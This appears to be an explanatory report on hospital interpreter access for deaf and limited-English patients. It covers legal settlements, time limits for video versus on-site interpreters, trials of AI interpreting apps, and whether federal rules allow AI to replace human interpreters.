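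The design of the log also matters. For scheduled care, Kaiser's log had to list every appointment of every deaf patient, so a reader could spot one for which nobody had requested an interpreter. Astria Health, a hospital and clinic group in Sunnyside, Washington, agreed in 2018 to log only requests. Neither log records whether the patient could follow the interpreter, so a session with a frozen picture looks like a request the hospital met. Mountain States Health Alliance, a hospital group based in Tennessee, and Providence both agreed to record video faults too, which is an improvement but again relies on staff noticing the faults.

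Monitoring also misses problems that the agreement doesn't cover. In January 2019, when the Vermont hospital should still have been reporting on its deaf patients under the agreement, a daughter interpreted surgical consent forms for her mother, Maria Ester Gutierrez, who speaks Spanish. Nobody outside the hospital was checking its service for Spanish speakers in the same way.

Kaiser had to keep its logs only while the agreement was in force, and its case closed after two years. A hospital could continue voluntarily at little cost, but its managers would have to want to read about problems when nobody else was asking them to.

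### How quickly must a person arrive?

Connecticut has the longest record of a time limit for providing interpreters. In 1998, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that 32 hospitals had settled a class action by agreeing to set up a statewide on-call system for interpreters. According to Connecticut Public, the hospitals had to provide an interpreter within an hour of notification for at least 80 percent of requests, and the state hospital association contracted with interpreters for the whole group. Sharing interpreters made sense because each hospital sees few signing patients, but together they see enough to keep interpreters on call.

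The decree later expired, and the state cut its own sign language interpreting service in 2016. Advocates say compliance lapsed once the decree ended, which implies that hospitals had been complying, at least roughly. By 2022 federal prosecutors had negotiated four settlements with Connecticut medical facilities in three years. There appears to be no published count of how often hospitals met the 80 percent target, so the evidence that the decree worked comes from people who wanted it to continue.

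Later agreements mostly allow two hours to provide an on-site interpreter, but they differ in when the two hours begin. The table compares the Connecticut terms and three later agreements with the standards published by the National Association of the Deaf. The Astria terms come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Astria Health*, and the Mountain States terms come from Corada's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Mountain States Health*.

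| Terms for unscheduled visits | Video interpreter | On-site interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut decree | Not stated | 1 hour after notification, for 80% of requests |
| Astria Health | 1 hour after assessment | 2 hours after the need becomes clear |
| Kaiser | 30 minutes after arrival | 2 hours after the need becomes clear |
| Mountain States | 30 minutes after assessment, if nobody can come within 2 hours | 2 hours after assessment |
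| National Association of the Deaf | 18 minutes after arrival | 2 hours after the request |

At Kaiser and Astria, staff try video first, and the two hours begin only when it becomes evident that video cannot work, so they never begin if a nurse thinks the picture is good enough. The Mountain States terms are better on this point because the time limit starts with the assessment, which every signing patient should get, and video is the second choice. If staff use video and it fails, they have 30 minutes to fix it, or less if the patient's condition demands it, before they must offer something else.

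Suppose a deaf patient with chest pain arrives at noon, and staff try video first, within the Association's limits. The interpreter appears at 12:18, but the picture immediately freezes. Staff spend half an hour trying to fix it, then call an agency at 12:48, and an on-site interpreter arrives at 2:48. If they had called the agency at noon and used video in the meantime, the interpreter would have arrived by 2:00, 48 minutes sooner. Calling early means the hospital will sometimes pay for an interpreter it turns out not to need, at $190 per booking under the Kansas contract. That seems a reasonable price in an emergency department that sees a few signing patients a week.

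### Contracts and coordinators

A hospital can't meet a time limit if its only interpreter agency has nobody free. Kaiser's agreement refers to one contracted agency during the years when requests went unfilled, and Kaiser then had to use at least two. UW Medical Center – Northwest and MultiCare must have three, and PeaceHealth Southwest five. Providence needs three for each location, according to The Daily Herald's *Following lawsuit, Providence commits to improved care for Deaf patients* (2024).

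A second and third contract may add little on a busy day, because the agencies in one city probably call many of the same freelance interpreters. If each agency could fill 70 percent of urgent requests and their failures were unrelated, three agencies would leave fewer than 3 percent unfilled. Under Washington's older state contract, a request could go through three contractors and still not be filled. Kaiser's terms address this better than requiring a set number of agencies would, because they require enough agencies to supply interpreters in every county where it has a facility.

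Contracts are at least easy to check and, unlike a coordinator, don't depend on anyone at the bedside. Kaiser must have a point person on duty at each location whenever it is open, who knows where the devices are, keeps them working, and knows how to find an interpreter at short notice. A coordinator like this might have got the video machine working at Bethesda.

Hospitals with coordinators still failed patients. The Vermont hospital employed a certified ASL interpreter as its coordinator when Julie Hay got 22 minutes of interpreting in three days. Northwest promised coordinators in 2017 and failed another patient in 2021. To help, a coordinator has to be told about the patient and be able to approve spending. The duties listed for the point person at Kaiser and Astria do not include approving the cost of an on-site interpreter, which Bethesda's supervisors needed permission to do.

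The newer terms are stricter. The Justice Department requires Northwest, under its new name, to have a coordinator on duty whenever it is open to the public. The Vermont hospital agreed to round-the-clock coverage in 2017. A coordinator who is always on duty and can book an interpreter without asking permission may well be the best of the unproven ideas, because the nurse has one number to call and no reason to refuse.

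### Deciding before the video starts

In 2016, the National Association of the Deaf and Deaf Seniors of America wrote standards that allow video only as a last resort, when no on-site interpreter is immediately available and the patient consents. Their suggested model policy lists four uses for video: while an on-site interpreter is on the way, for stays under two hours, for conversations that come up outside the interpreter's scheduled hours, and when the patient has no preference for an on-site interpreter or video has proved effective.

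The Association also lists conditions under which staff should not use video at all. These include a patient who is a child, is in pain, is medicated or has poor sight; a conversation about consent, surgery, diagnosis, treatment or prognosis; and the presence of several people. Taken literally, the list rules out almost every conversation for which a hospital would need an interpreter. That is hard to reconcile with the Association's permission to use video for short visits, so a hospital would have to choose which to follow.

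The settlements have shorter lists. Kaiser's staff must still consider, for each patient, whether the person can see the screen, move their head and arms, and think clearly, and whether the conversation is complex and fast with several people in the room. Northwest is barred from using video for certain complex or lengthy appointments, a rule a scheduler can apply before the patient arrives. Barbara Prine, the Vermont patients' lawyer, told VTDigger that hospitals should use on-site interpreters to discuss medical complaints, procedures and consent, and video only for a nurse's brief check on a patient who has already met an on-site interpreter. Her rule is the simplest to apply, and it is close to what the deaf patients in Yabe's survey wanted.

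No hospital appears to have published results for any of these lists. The lists would help most in clear cases, such as when Swedish First Hill offered deaf-blind patients a screen, and least when a patient can see but is too tired to concentrate.

Hospitals usually have to apply such a list through an assessment when the patient books or arrives. Astria's model form records which kind of interpreter the patient wants, including one who uses tactile signing. But the form is in written English and does not ask whether an interpreter on a screen would be adequate. "Video translation services" appears further down, in a list of devices that includes amplifiers and note-takers. A patient who ticks "American Sign Language (ASL) interpreter" may expect an interpreter in the room and get one on a tablet.

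A single assessment can also go out of date, because a patient who could use video on Monday may be sedated on Tuesday. Kaiser's staff must ask again at every visit, and the Association wants hospitals to ask again during a stay.

Providence has gone further than the law's requirement of primary consideration by pledging to defer to patients who ask for an on-site interpreter, My Edmonds News (2024) reported. The decision then belongs to the patient, who is the only one who can tell whether the picture is readable, instead of the nurse. Such a rule could have helped the Bethesda patients, several of whom asked for an on-site interpreter and did not get one, but not the family in *McCullum*, who never asked.

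A 2025 Nevada bill would have required health facilities to tell deaf patients that they could ask for an interpreter, and to make a good-faith effort to find one in person, with remote interpreting as the alternative. It failed in June, according to LegiPlex's *Nevada Assembly Bill AB395* (2025).

### Rules for the machine, training and certificates

The federal standard for video describes a good result but doesn't specify how to measure it. The National Association of the Deaf recommends specific targets, including a connection of at least 1,024 kilobits a second, a picture of 720 lines at 30 frames a second, and an answer from a video interpreter within 45 seconds. It also tells hospitals to buy twice as many machines as they think they need. Its most useful rule is probably the weekly equipment test, because technicians can run it without a patient. They would have to test on the ward,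 since a machine that works in the supervisor's office may not work in a room with a weak signal.

The federal rule has not made hospitals check whether their video interpreting systems comply. According to Disability Rights Advocates, Providence agreed only in 2024 to find out whether its connections and hardware could meet the federal specifications, more than 13 years after the Justice Department issued them.

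The Association also gives the video interpreter a duty to tell staff to stop using video when it isn't working. This is better than relying on the nurse, because the interpreter can ask the patient in sign language. However, the interpreter cannot see the picture the patient sees, and may be reluctant to tell a client that the company's product has failed.

Training has been tried more than any other safeguard, but most staff rarely use what they learn. If 300 signing patients a year each meet five nurses, and the hospital employs 2,000 nurses, the average nurse meets fewer than one signing patient a year. Vermont Public's *After Complaints, UVM Medical Center Plans Improved Services For Deaf Patients* (2017) describes complaints that staff did not know how to get an on-site interpreter, which made training an obvious remedy there. Providence now requires annual training. At Kaiser, most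 staff had to attend training, but doctors on the medical staff, who explain the diagnosis, only had to receive the policy by email.

Good practice did not spread to other hospitals on its own. The Vermont medical center settled in 2017, but Brattleboro Memorial, a smaller hospital in the same state, had failures dating from at least 2018. In January 2026, Brattleboro agreed to much the same grievance procedure, training and round-the-clock administrator as the medical center.

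Certification works before the session begins, so it doesn't depend on anyone at the bedside noticing a problem. The ADA's definition of a qualified interpreter does not require a certificate, but the National Association of the Deaf wants interpreters to be certified, have medical training and get a break after an hour. The best evidence for certification is indirect. In the study by Flores and colleagues, Spanish interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made far fewer potentially serious errors, but the researchers measured training, not certification. Nobody has shown the same for sign language interpreting over video.

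Private lawsuits led to some of the most detailed promises in this record, including Connecticut's on-call system. Providence's patients won a say in its new policies and training, a consultant on access for deaf patients, and $135,000 for their lawyers' fees and costs. Northwest's first settlement, which did not hold, also came from a private suit. Lawsuits seem good at getting rules written, but someone then has to keep checking that hospitals follow them.

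### When there is nobody to send

A hospital manager could fairly object that strict duties to send a person will make some patients wait longer. An interpreter who lives 100 miles away needs about an hour and 40 minutes to travel, so a two-hour limit leaves 20 minutes to find them and for them to set out. Rogers and colleagues found that waiting for an interpreter could delay care, and that providers sometimes booked unqualified interpreters because nobody else was available. A strict deadline could make that more common.

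Cancelling a visit is worse than using a video interpreter. Astria's agreement arose from the case of a deaf-blind man with diabetes who asked for a tactile interpreter for five clinic visits in early 2017. By his account, the clinic failed to provide one, and four of the visits were cancelled without his getting care. Video could not have helped him, but a deaf patient who can see might reasonably prefer a video interpreter today to an in-person one in three weeks.

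Interpreters are also scarce across whole regions, so booking one for a patient can leave another patient without one. An on-site interpreter who stays with one inpatient for three eight-hour days could have covered 12 two-hour clinic appointments. If the inpatient talks to staff for 90 minutes a day, it is hard to justify keeping an interpreter at the bedside all day while clinic patients go without.

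Some of the agreements already make exceptions for when a hospital can't get an interpreter in time. Astria is not at fault for a late interpreter if it makes and documents at least five attempts to find one and keeps the patient informed, and it can ask prosecutors to relax the time limits if they prove impossible to meet. Mountain States must tell a patient when none of its agencies can cover a scheduled appointment and let the patient choose between a new date and video. That seems the fairest exception, because the patient decides whether delay or video is worse and the hospital must still try to find an interpreter first.

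Even the lawyers who sue over video interpreting accept that it has a place. In Seattle Weekly's *Providence St. Joseph Health sued for discrimination against Deaf patients*, Meredith Weaver of Disability Rights Advocates called it a useful tool for rural places with few ASL interpreters. The lawsuit alleged that Providence, around Seattle, had failed to provide interpreters for appointments that patients had requested months in advance. A shortage of interpreters may explain some of those failures too, but a hospital with months to prepare has time to call every agency on its list.

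## How well do AI interpreters work, and where do hospitals use them?

In Spanish, AI interpreters can convey the medical meaning of short, clearly spoken sentences almost as well as trained people. They do worse with doctors' everyday speech, and much worse in languages such as Burmese and Swahili. Hospitals mostly use AI to draft written translations that a person checks. Live AI interpreting seems to have spread further in community clinics, while hospitals are still trying it out.

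### From one voice to another

AI interpreters usually consist of several separate programs that run in sequence. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage app built at UTHealth Houston, a Texas medical university. When a doctor asks a patient with sinus trouble, "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?", the app records the question and a speech recogniser turns it into English text. The app then checks that text against the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms, which may let it correct a misheard drug name. A translation program turns the English into Spanish, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. The patient's answer goes through the same stages in the other direction.

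The app takes 9.7 seconds per message on average. The researchers consider this short enough for smooth conversation, which seems generous. Their test scripts have 33 lines in total, so the doctor and patient would spend more than five minutes waiting for the app.

A newer design uses one model for the whole job. Developers train it on matched recordings, such as the same sentence spoken in English and in Spanish. The model cuts the incoming sound into short slices, represents each as numbers, and predicts the matching sound in the other language. It can translate faster than a chain and keep some of the speaker's tone, such as worry. But a chain produces a transcript that a reviewer can check, and it has a stage where a hospital can add its own drug names. A single model may lack both features unless its developers build them in.

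Product labels don't help buyers tell whether a system uses a single model or a chain that goes through text. Boostlingo, an interpreting platform, offers "speech-to-speech" conversion, but *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, uses that term for the chain. There is little published evidence from hospitals about single models.

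Clinical speech is hard for either design. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) lists accents, switching between languages, people talking over each other, background noise and unfinished sentences as difficulties. In a chain, the later programs never receive the original sound, so they can't recover what the recogniser lost. If a patient answers "no" to a question about allergies while her daughter says "penicillin", a recogniser using one microphone may transcribe "no penicillin", and even a perfect translation would repeat the error.

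Numbers and drug names are risky because the wrong version often makes sense too. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, and both can be plausible doses. Even pharmacists confuse hydroxyzine, which treats itching, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The stage that tidies the transcript can fix such errors, but it can also replace a rare name with a common one, making the transcript look more trustworthy. Pauses also cause problems. If a patient says "I take it every day", stops to think, and adds "except when I'm drinking", the app may have already translated the first half.

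### A mistake that neither side can hear

Errors in small words that reverse a sentence's meaning are the hardest to catch. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) recorded one such error in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*. The doctor said, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache." Translated into another language and back into English, this became "If you don't have a headache every morning." Their table doesn't show whether the app or a human interpreter made this mistake, but they report that the app sometimes conveyed the opposite of what the doctor meant.

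The same error could occur in a clinic where a patient wakes with a headache most days. The doctor prescribes a preventive tablet that works only if he takes it daily, and tells him to take it every morning, even if he has no headache. The speech recogniser gets every word right, but the translator drops "even". The patient hears, in a clear and confident voice, that he should take the tablet every morning if he has no headache, so he decides to skip it on days when he does. When the doctor asks whether he understands, he says yes, and the app translates his answer correctly, so the doctor doesn't notice the error.

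The doctor sees an accurate transcript of what she said above a translation she cannot read, and the patient sees a grammatical sentence in his own language. Neither has any reason to suspect a mistranslation, whereas a deaf patient using video interpreting can see when the picture freezes.

A human interpreter could make the same mistake, but might also find it odd to give a headache tablet to someone without headaches, and ask the doctor about it. Software could do this too if developers added such a check. Without that check, the doctor's best protection is to ask the patient to explain how he will take the tablets. Feinberg and colleagues recommend this technique, called teach-back, even with qualified interpreters.

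### LingualAI against certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues, who work at the university that built LingualAI, tested the app on three scripted ear, nose and throat visits between English and Spanish speakers. Two pairs of native speakers recorded the scripts. The app and two certified interpreters translated every line, and nine bilingual clinicians scored the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which were the app's. The researchers had decided in advance that LingualAI would be close enough to the interpreters if they could be confident that it scored less than 0.30 points below them.

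| Measure | Interpreters | LingualAI | Close enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct medical terms | 4.81 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Meaning preserved | 4.82 | 4.70 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | Yes |
| Grammar | 4.88 | 4.67 | No |
| Vocabulary | 4.85 | 4.67 | No |
| Cultural fit | 4.89 | 4.49 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | No |
| Pacing | 4.88 | 4.46 | No |
| Rhythm and intonation | 4.89 | 4.30 | No |
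| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 4.81 | 4.23 | No |
| Confidence in using it clinically | 4.82 | 4.22 | No |

Grammar and vocabulary narrowly missed the 0.30 cutoff. Their average gaps were about 0.2, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap slightly above 0.30. Clarity, cultural fit and the voice measures missed by more. The clinicians described monotone speech, abrupt phrasing and odd pauses. For example, a reassuring remark that swelling would go down was spoken in a mechanical rhythm.

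The synthetic voice probably revealed which interpretations came from the app, and this may have lowered its scores. But the test was easy because the speakers followed a script and nobody interrupted. The clinicians' ratings agreed only modestly, and just four clinicians rated the third script.

Averages are a poor measure of safety, though. A system that translated 32 of the 33 lines perfectly and reversed the meaning of the last would score 4.88 for meaning, higher than the interpreters, if the clinicians gave the bad line a 1. Most of LingualAI's errors concerned delivery, the researchers found, which is reassuring, but a hospital would want to know how many lines were dangerously wrong. The researchers recommend the app when interpreters are scarce and do not think their results support replacing certified interpreters.

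### Google Translate on real doctors' speech

Feinberg and colleagues directly counted dangerous errors in interpretations of 14 passages from recordings of real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and included "um" and unfinished thoughts. In early 2026 a researcher read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Qualified interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English translated all the interpretations back into English. An experienced clinician then judged which errors mattered medically, without knowing the language or whether Google Translate or an interpreter had made them.

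| Language | App: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six (out of 84) | 28 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

If a doctor speaks 1,000 words during a visit, that is about 13 such passages. At these rates, the app would make roughly two clinically significant errors in Spanish and seven in Burmese, while interpreters would average fewer than one. These estimates are rough because each language had only 14 passages.

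The human interpreters had completed four-week courses, and none had national board certification. Accuracy also depended on the individual. The Amharic interpreter got the wording wrong in nine passages, compared with six for the app, and made three of the four clinically significant errors by the human interpreters. A hospital with only a weak interpreter in some language might therefore gain little by using that person instead of the app.

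Parts of the method could have widened the gap. After checking 20 passages together, one researcher graded the app's wording and another graded the interpreters', so a difference in strictness may have affected which errors reached the clinician. Translating back into English can also add errors. On the other hand, the researcher read to the app without the accents, noise and interruptions of a real clinic. The study also tested only the doctor's half of the conversation, and a frightened patient's answers are probably harder to translate. In the Houston trial, the interpreters most clearly outperformed on vocabulary and cultural fit when translating what patients said.

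The two trials had mostly similar results for Spanish. LingualAI came close to the interpreters on meaning, and Google Translate got the medically important content right in 12 of 14 passages. LingualAI had clean sentences and was designed for clinics. Singh and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of three commercial apps with professional interpreters, which found none of the apps suitable for safe two-way conversation.

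Both trials used fixed material with no patient present, so neither tested the interpreters' ability to ask questions. Because asking questions is one of the main things an interpreter does, the trials probably understate the difference between a good interpreter and the software.

### Other languages and newer models

Researchers have tested written translation in more languages than live speech. Some AI interpreters transcribe speech, translate the text and then voice the translation, so these results give a rough idea of how well such systems could work if they transcribed every word correctly. *Beyond translation* (2026), a review, reports a 2025 study of hospital discharge instructions in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90 percent of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89 percent right and Google Translate about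 80 percent, and up to 6 percent of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

Briva-Iglesias describes another 2025 study, which compared AI with professional translators in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The AI came acceptably close only in Spanish. An earlier study cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* found that ChatGPT beat Google Translate in Spanish but did worse in Vietnamese, and that its Russian translations were poor. Russian has many speakers and plenty of written text, so hospitals cannot assume that AI is safe to use in a language just because it is widely spoken.

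These figures are old because OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and models have improved greatly since then. The newest models probably make far fewer errors in text, but published trials of live medical interpreting have not yet covered them. Julia Liou, who runs Asian Health Services, a clinic group in Oakland, told Haynes that AI translation had improved a lot within a year and was "not bad, but not there yet."

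Part of the delay comes from how researchers test translations. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) points out that the traditional method needs a bilingual expert for every pair of languages. The software is therefore hardest to check in the languages for which hospitals struggle to find interpreters.

Fewer translation errors may not mean that patients understand more. In a London trial, *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, researchers gave healthy Bengali or Sylheti speakers a booklet about cancer drugs, translated by either a machine or a professional. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional translation had one. Only 19 of 121 readers understood the purpose of the treatment, and the type of translation made no difference. This doesn't show that the errors are harmless,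 because so few readers understood either version that the trial could hardly have detected extra confusion from the machine translation.

Studies of live conversations have mostly asked whether people were satisfied. In one study cited by Feinberg and colleagues, health professionals using voice translation reported achieving their goals in over 80 percent of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 percent. Feinberg's team takes this as a sign that clinicians overestimate their success. It could also mean that the conversations were clumsy but good enough for simple tasks. Deciding between these explanations would require checking what patients understood.

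### What patients made of it

In a study published in NEJM Catalyst, a journal about healthcare delivery, 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients compared AI with a human interpreter on video. They watched simulated surgical follow-up visits, one with each kind of interpreter, and then gave interviews, according to Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), a summary that the study's senior author checked.

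The patients liked AI for quick, routine conversations. They valued its speed and privacy, and the feeling of talking directly to the doctor. They preferred a human interpreter on video for emotional or complicated conversations. Some doubted that AI would handle dialects well, while others worried about technical delays on video and whether the remote interpreter would convey the message faithfully.

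This is useful evidence about what patients want, but it can't show whether they would notice a bad translation. People watching a simulated visit also have no pain or diagnosis to worry about. Abramovitch (2026) reports in *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study* that No Barrier supplied the AI and Jeenie supplied the video interpreters. Abramovitch, who co-founded No Barrier, presents the study as support for combining AI with human interpreters, which fits both what patients said and the company's interests.

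### California: drafts for people to check

Children's Hospital Los Angeles uses AI to translate written discharge instructions. Interpreters used to spend up to two hours on each set, so one interpreter could finish about four a day. Staff now paste the English into a program from Jaide Health, a Boston start-up, and an interpreter corrects the draft in five to ten minutes. Haynes reports that all the hospital's interpreters use the program for this work.

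Jaide evaluated the Spanish summaries using the interpreters' feedback and found that more than 99 percent were "medically acceptable". Jaide sells the product, but the interpreters had no obvious reason to flatter it. An interpreter who spends ten minutes on each draft could check 48 in an eight-hour day. If one draft in 100 were unacceptable, the interpreter would see one about every two days and would have to catch it, but it is easy to stop reading carefully after dozens of good drafts.

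Contra Costa Health, a county system near San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages and struggles to cover nights and rare languages such as Khmu. It is testing AI drafts of written material. County policy requires a human to check anything clinical, although doctors have some discretion in an emergency when no interpreter is available. Staff complain of dropped calls and old equipment. AI interpreting that runs on a distant server would depend on the same network, although LingualAI has an offline mode.

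Live AI interpreting has gone further in community clinics. No Barrier operates at more than 150 sites in 12 states, including some community health centres, according to Haynes's survey of vendors. LanguageLine, the largest supplier of human remote interpreters to US hospitals, also sells an automated interpreter that can transfer a call to a person. Another start-up, Opalite, reports that its translations were rated above those of certified interpreters in a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine. Haynes drew these details from interviews and company materials, so they are weaker evidence of how well the products work than an independent trial would be.

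### Hospitals in Australia and Ireland

Monash Health in Melbourne is testing an AI interpreting tool in its hospitals and clinics. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reports that Monash is developing the tool with Heidi, an Australian company best known for software that writes doctors' notes. It initially covers ten languages and works in consultations and on wards. Human interpreters remain available, particularly for complex or sensitive conversations. About 45 percent of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home, so the trial could produce much better evidence than a few scripted visits. That depends on whether Monash records the conversations and has bilingual reviewers check them, rather than just asking staff if they liked the tool.

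St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year, about 26 times a day, and was looking for technology to help with patients who speak little or no English, according to Waterford News & Star's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). In *Lost in translation*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Irish Times, Emerson presented AI translation in healthcare as a good news story and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

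Emergency departments are a difficult setting for interpreting in some ways, because they are noisy and hurried and cannot book interpreters ahead. But many of the questions there are short and predictable, such as where it hurts and when it started. A conversation about whether to stop cancer treatment is quieter but much harder to translate. Success in an emergency department would therefore be good evidence that AI interpreters can handle triage, but weaker evidence that they can handle conversations in an oncology clinic.

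In September 2024, Northern Ireland's Southern health trust began a six-month pilot of a simpler device, a handheld translator. The device had reached at least 20 family doctors' practices by October, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024).

### AI as the interpreter's assistant

AI can also help a human interpreter without speaking to the patient. Software could pick out numbers, doses and drug names from the doctor's speech and display them on the interpreter's screen. This would especially suit video interpreting, because the interpreter already has a screen and often struggles to hear. An interpreter unsure whether the doctor said 15 or 50 mg could check the screen instead of interrupting. But the software might display the wrong dose, and a tired interpreter might trust it over what they heard.

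Most research on AI in spoken interpreting has been about this kind of assistance rather than replacing interpreters, according to Briva-Iglesias. In healthcare, AI is already sold for more routine tasks. Haynes reports that large interpreting companies are adding it to route calls, match patients with interpreters and prepare documents.

Singh and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement in which LingualAI would handle routine conversation while a certified interpreter watched and could correct it or take over. The app would bring in the interpreter if its confidence were low, the subject were serious or someone asked. Opalite already sells a version of this, in which staff can view and correct translations as they happen.

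Such a system could let a few interpreters cover many patients, but the alarms would miss some of the worst errors. In the headache example, the speech recogniser picked up every word, so the software might report high confidence, and the patient would not ask for help because nothing seemed wrong. A supervising interpreter would catch the mistake only by listening at that moment, and someone following four conversations can properly listen to only one at a time. The arrangement works best if the hospital decides beforehand which conversations need a human interpreter throughout and relies on the alarms only for unexpected problems.

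### Sign language is far behind

The trials in Houston and Georgia and the pilot in Melbourne all involved spoken languages. There appears to be no hospital trial of AI that interprets between ASL and English.

The chain design works poorly for signing. ASL has no written form, so a recogniser has no ordinary text to produce. Researchers sometimes label each sign with an English word in capitals, but these labels usually leave out the facial expressions that mark a question. Signers also assign people to points in space. A patient may place her mother on the left and her sister on the right, then point left a minute later to say that her mother had breast cancer. Software that follows only the hands would lose track of which relative she meant.

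Developers also have much less signing data to train on. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. YouTube-ASL, a collection of captioned signing videos that Google researchers published in 2023, was unusually large for its field at about 1,000 hours. Models have improved a great deal since then and may need less data, but the imbalance helps explain why AI handles signing so much worse than speech.

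A patient on a ward may have a drip in one arm, lie on her side or sign with one hand, as George Lareau did while holding the iPad. A human interpreter can often work out what such a patient means, but software trained on people who sit upright and face the camera would probably do worse.

In the other direction, a computer-generated figure called a signing avatar can turn English into signs. Its hands, eyebrows, mouth and posture must be accurate and in time with each other. In a 2018 statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters accepted that avatars might suit fixed, pre-recorded information, such as announcements at a railway station, but opposed using them for live or complex information. Following this, a hospital could reasonably use an avatar to sign directions to the X-ray department, if deaf signers have checked the message,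 and use a human interpreter to explain the results.

Speech recognition already helps some deaf and hard-of-hearing patients. Those who read English comfortably can follow live captions on a phone, which is quicker than waiting for a nurse to write notes. But captions, like notes, are in written English, which is a drawback for patients who rely on ASL.

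## May a hospital replace a human interpreter with AI?

A hospital is probably not allowed to replace a human interpreter with AI for conversations about diagnosis, treatment or consent. The federal rule now in force requires hospitals to offer patients with limited English a qualified interpreter, and its definition of that term fits a person much better than a program. But the rule does not mention live AI speech, and no court appears to have decided whether software can qualify. Patients with limited English also have a much weaker right to sue than deaf patients, so a hospital that uses AI anyway faces less risk of lawsuits than one that neglects deaf patients.

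### Interpreters, translators and machines

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It does not mention language, but the Supreme Court applied it to language in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), when it ruled that San Francisco's schools had to help Chinese-speaking pupils who could not follow lessons in English. The court relied on a federal regulation against practices that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose.

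The 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is far more specific. Its language provisions, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, cover interpretation (live speech) and translation (writing) separately.

For live speech, a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to healthcare organisations, defines a qualified interpreter as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in spoken English and another language, and who can interpret accurately and impartially without omissions. The interpreter must also preserve the speaker's tone and emotional level, and follow the profession's ethics, including confidentiality.

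A hospital may use machine translation for written text, but a qualified human translator must review it if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, technical or non-literal. Discharge instructions would usually meet all three conditions. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where interpreters correct AI drafts, seems to follow this rule, provided those interpreters also qualify as translators. To qualify, they must have demonstrated skill in writing, which a good interpreter may lack.

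The rule also sets standards for remote interpreting. The video standards resemble the disability standard, except that the picture must show faces but need not show hands and arms. The audio standards require clear voices and a connection without lags or irregular pauses.

### Does the rule cover live AI speech?

The federal language-access rule bans replacing a human interpreter with AI by implication at most. The case for a ban rests on the duty to offer a qualified interpreter. The rule's definition of that interpreter describes "someone" with professional ethics, which implies a person. Handouts from CCHI, which certifies healthcare interpreters, show that the rule defines oral language assistance as the work of a qualified interpreter or qualified bilingual staff. The rule also stops hospitals from relying on bilingual employees who have not shown that they are qualified, so it would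 be odd if hospitals could use an app without similar proof.

Haynes concludes that neither federal nor California rules recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified medical interpreter. She also reports that HHS does not allow AI to replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations. The 2024 letter is less explicit about this.

*What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the National Health Law Program, states that machine translation includes speech-based systems, which would bring them under the translation rule. A human would then have to review the software's output in any important conversation. Nobody can do that before the patient hears it, so a hospital would need an interpreter listening throughout. But the rule refers to "underlying text" and "source documents", and HHS describes machine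 translation as text-based.

An AI interpreter built as a chain of programs produces text, but a single speech-to-speech model may not. If the translation rule applied only where there was a transcript, it would regulate the design that is easier to check and exempt the harder one, which HHS is very unlikely to have intended.

Vendors already sell AI for clinical use. One vendor, No Barrier, describes its product as compliant with the Affordable Care Act, and Opalite's customers use its software in clinical discussions, according to Haynes. A vendor could argue that the rule requires a "human" translator for written text but does not use that word for interpreters, so software qualifies if it is accurate, impartial and confidential. This argument is weak because the rest of the rule's definition of an interpreter describes a person who has proved a skill and accepts professional duties.

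Treating the software as the qualified interpreter would also create a new problem for the vendor. If the software ran on a distant server, it would presumably have to meet the audio standard, and LingualAI's pause of almost ten seconds per message could count as a lag. A vendor could reply that the standard concerns the connection, not the time the software needs to translate.

A better argument is that hospitals only have to *offer* a qualified interpreter, and patients may decline. A hospital could therefore offer a human interpreter and let the patient choose AI. This seems sound as long as the patient gets a real choice, which would require hearing the offer in their own language before the AI session begins. It would not be enough for a nurse to start the app and mention in English that an interpreter is also available.

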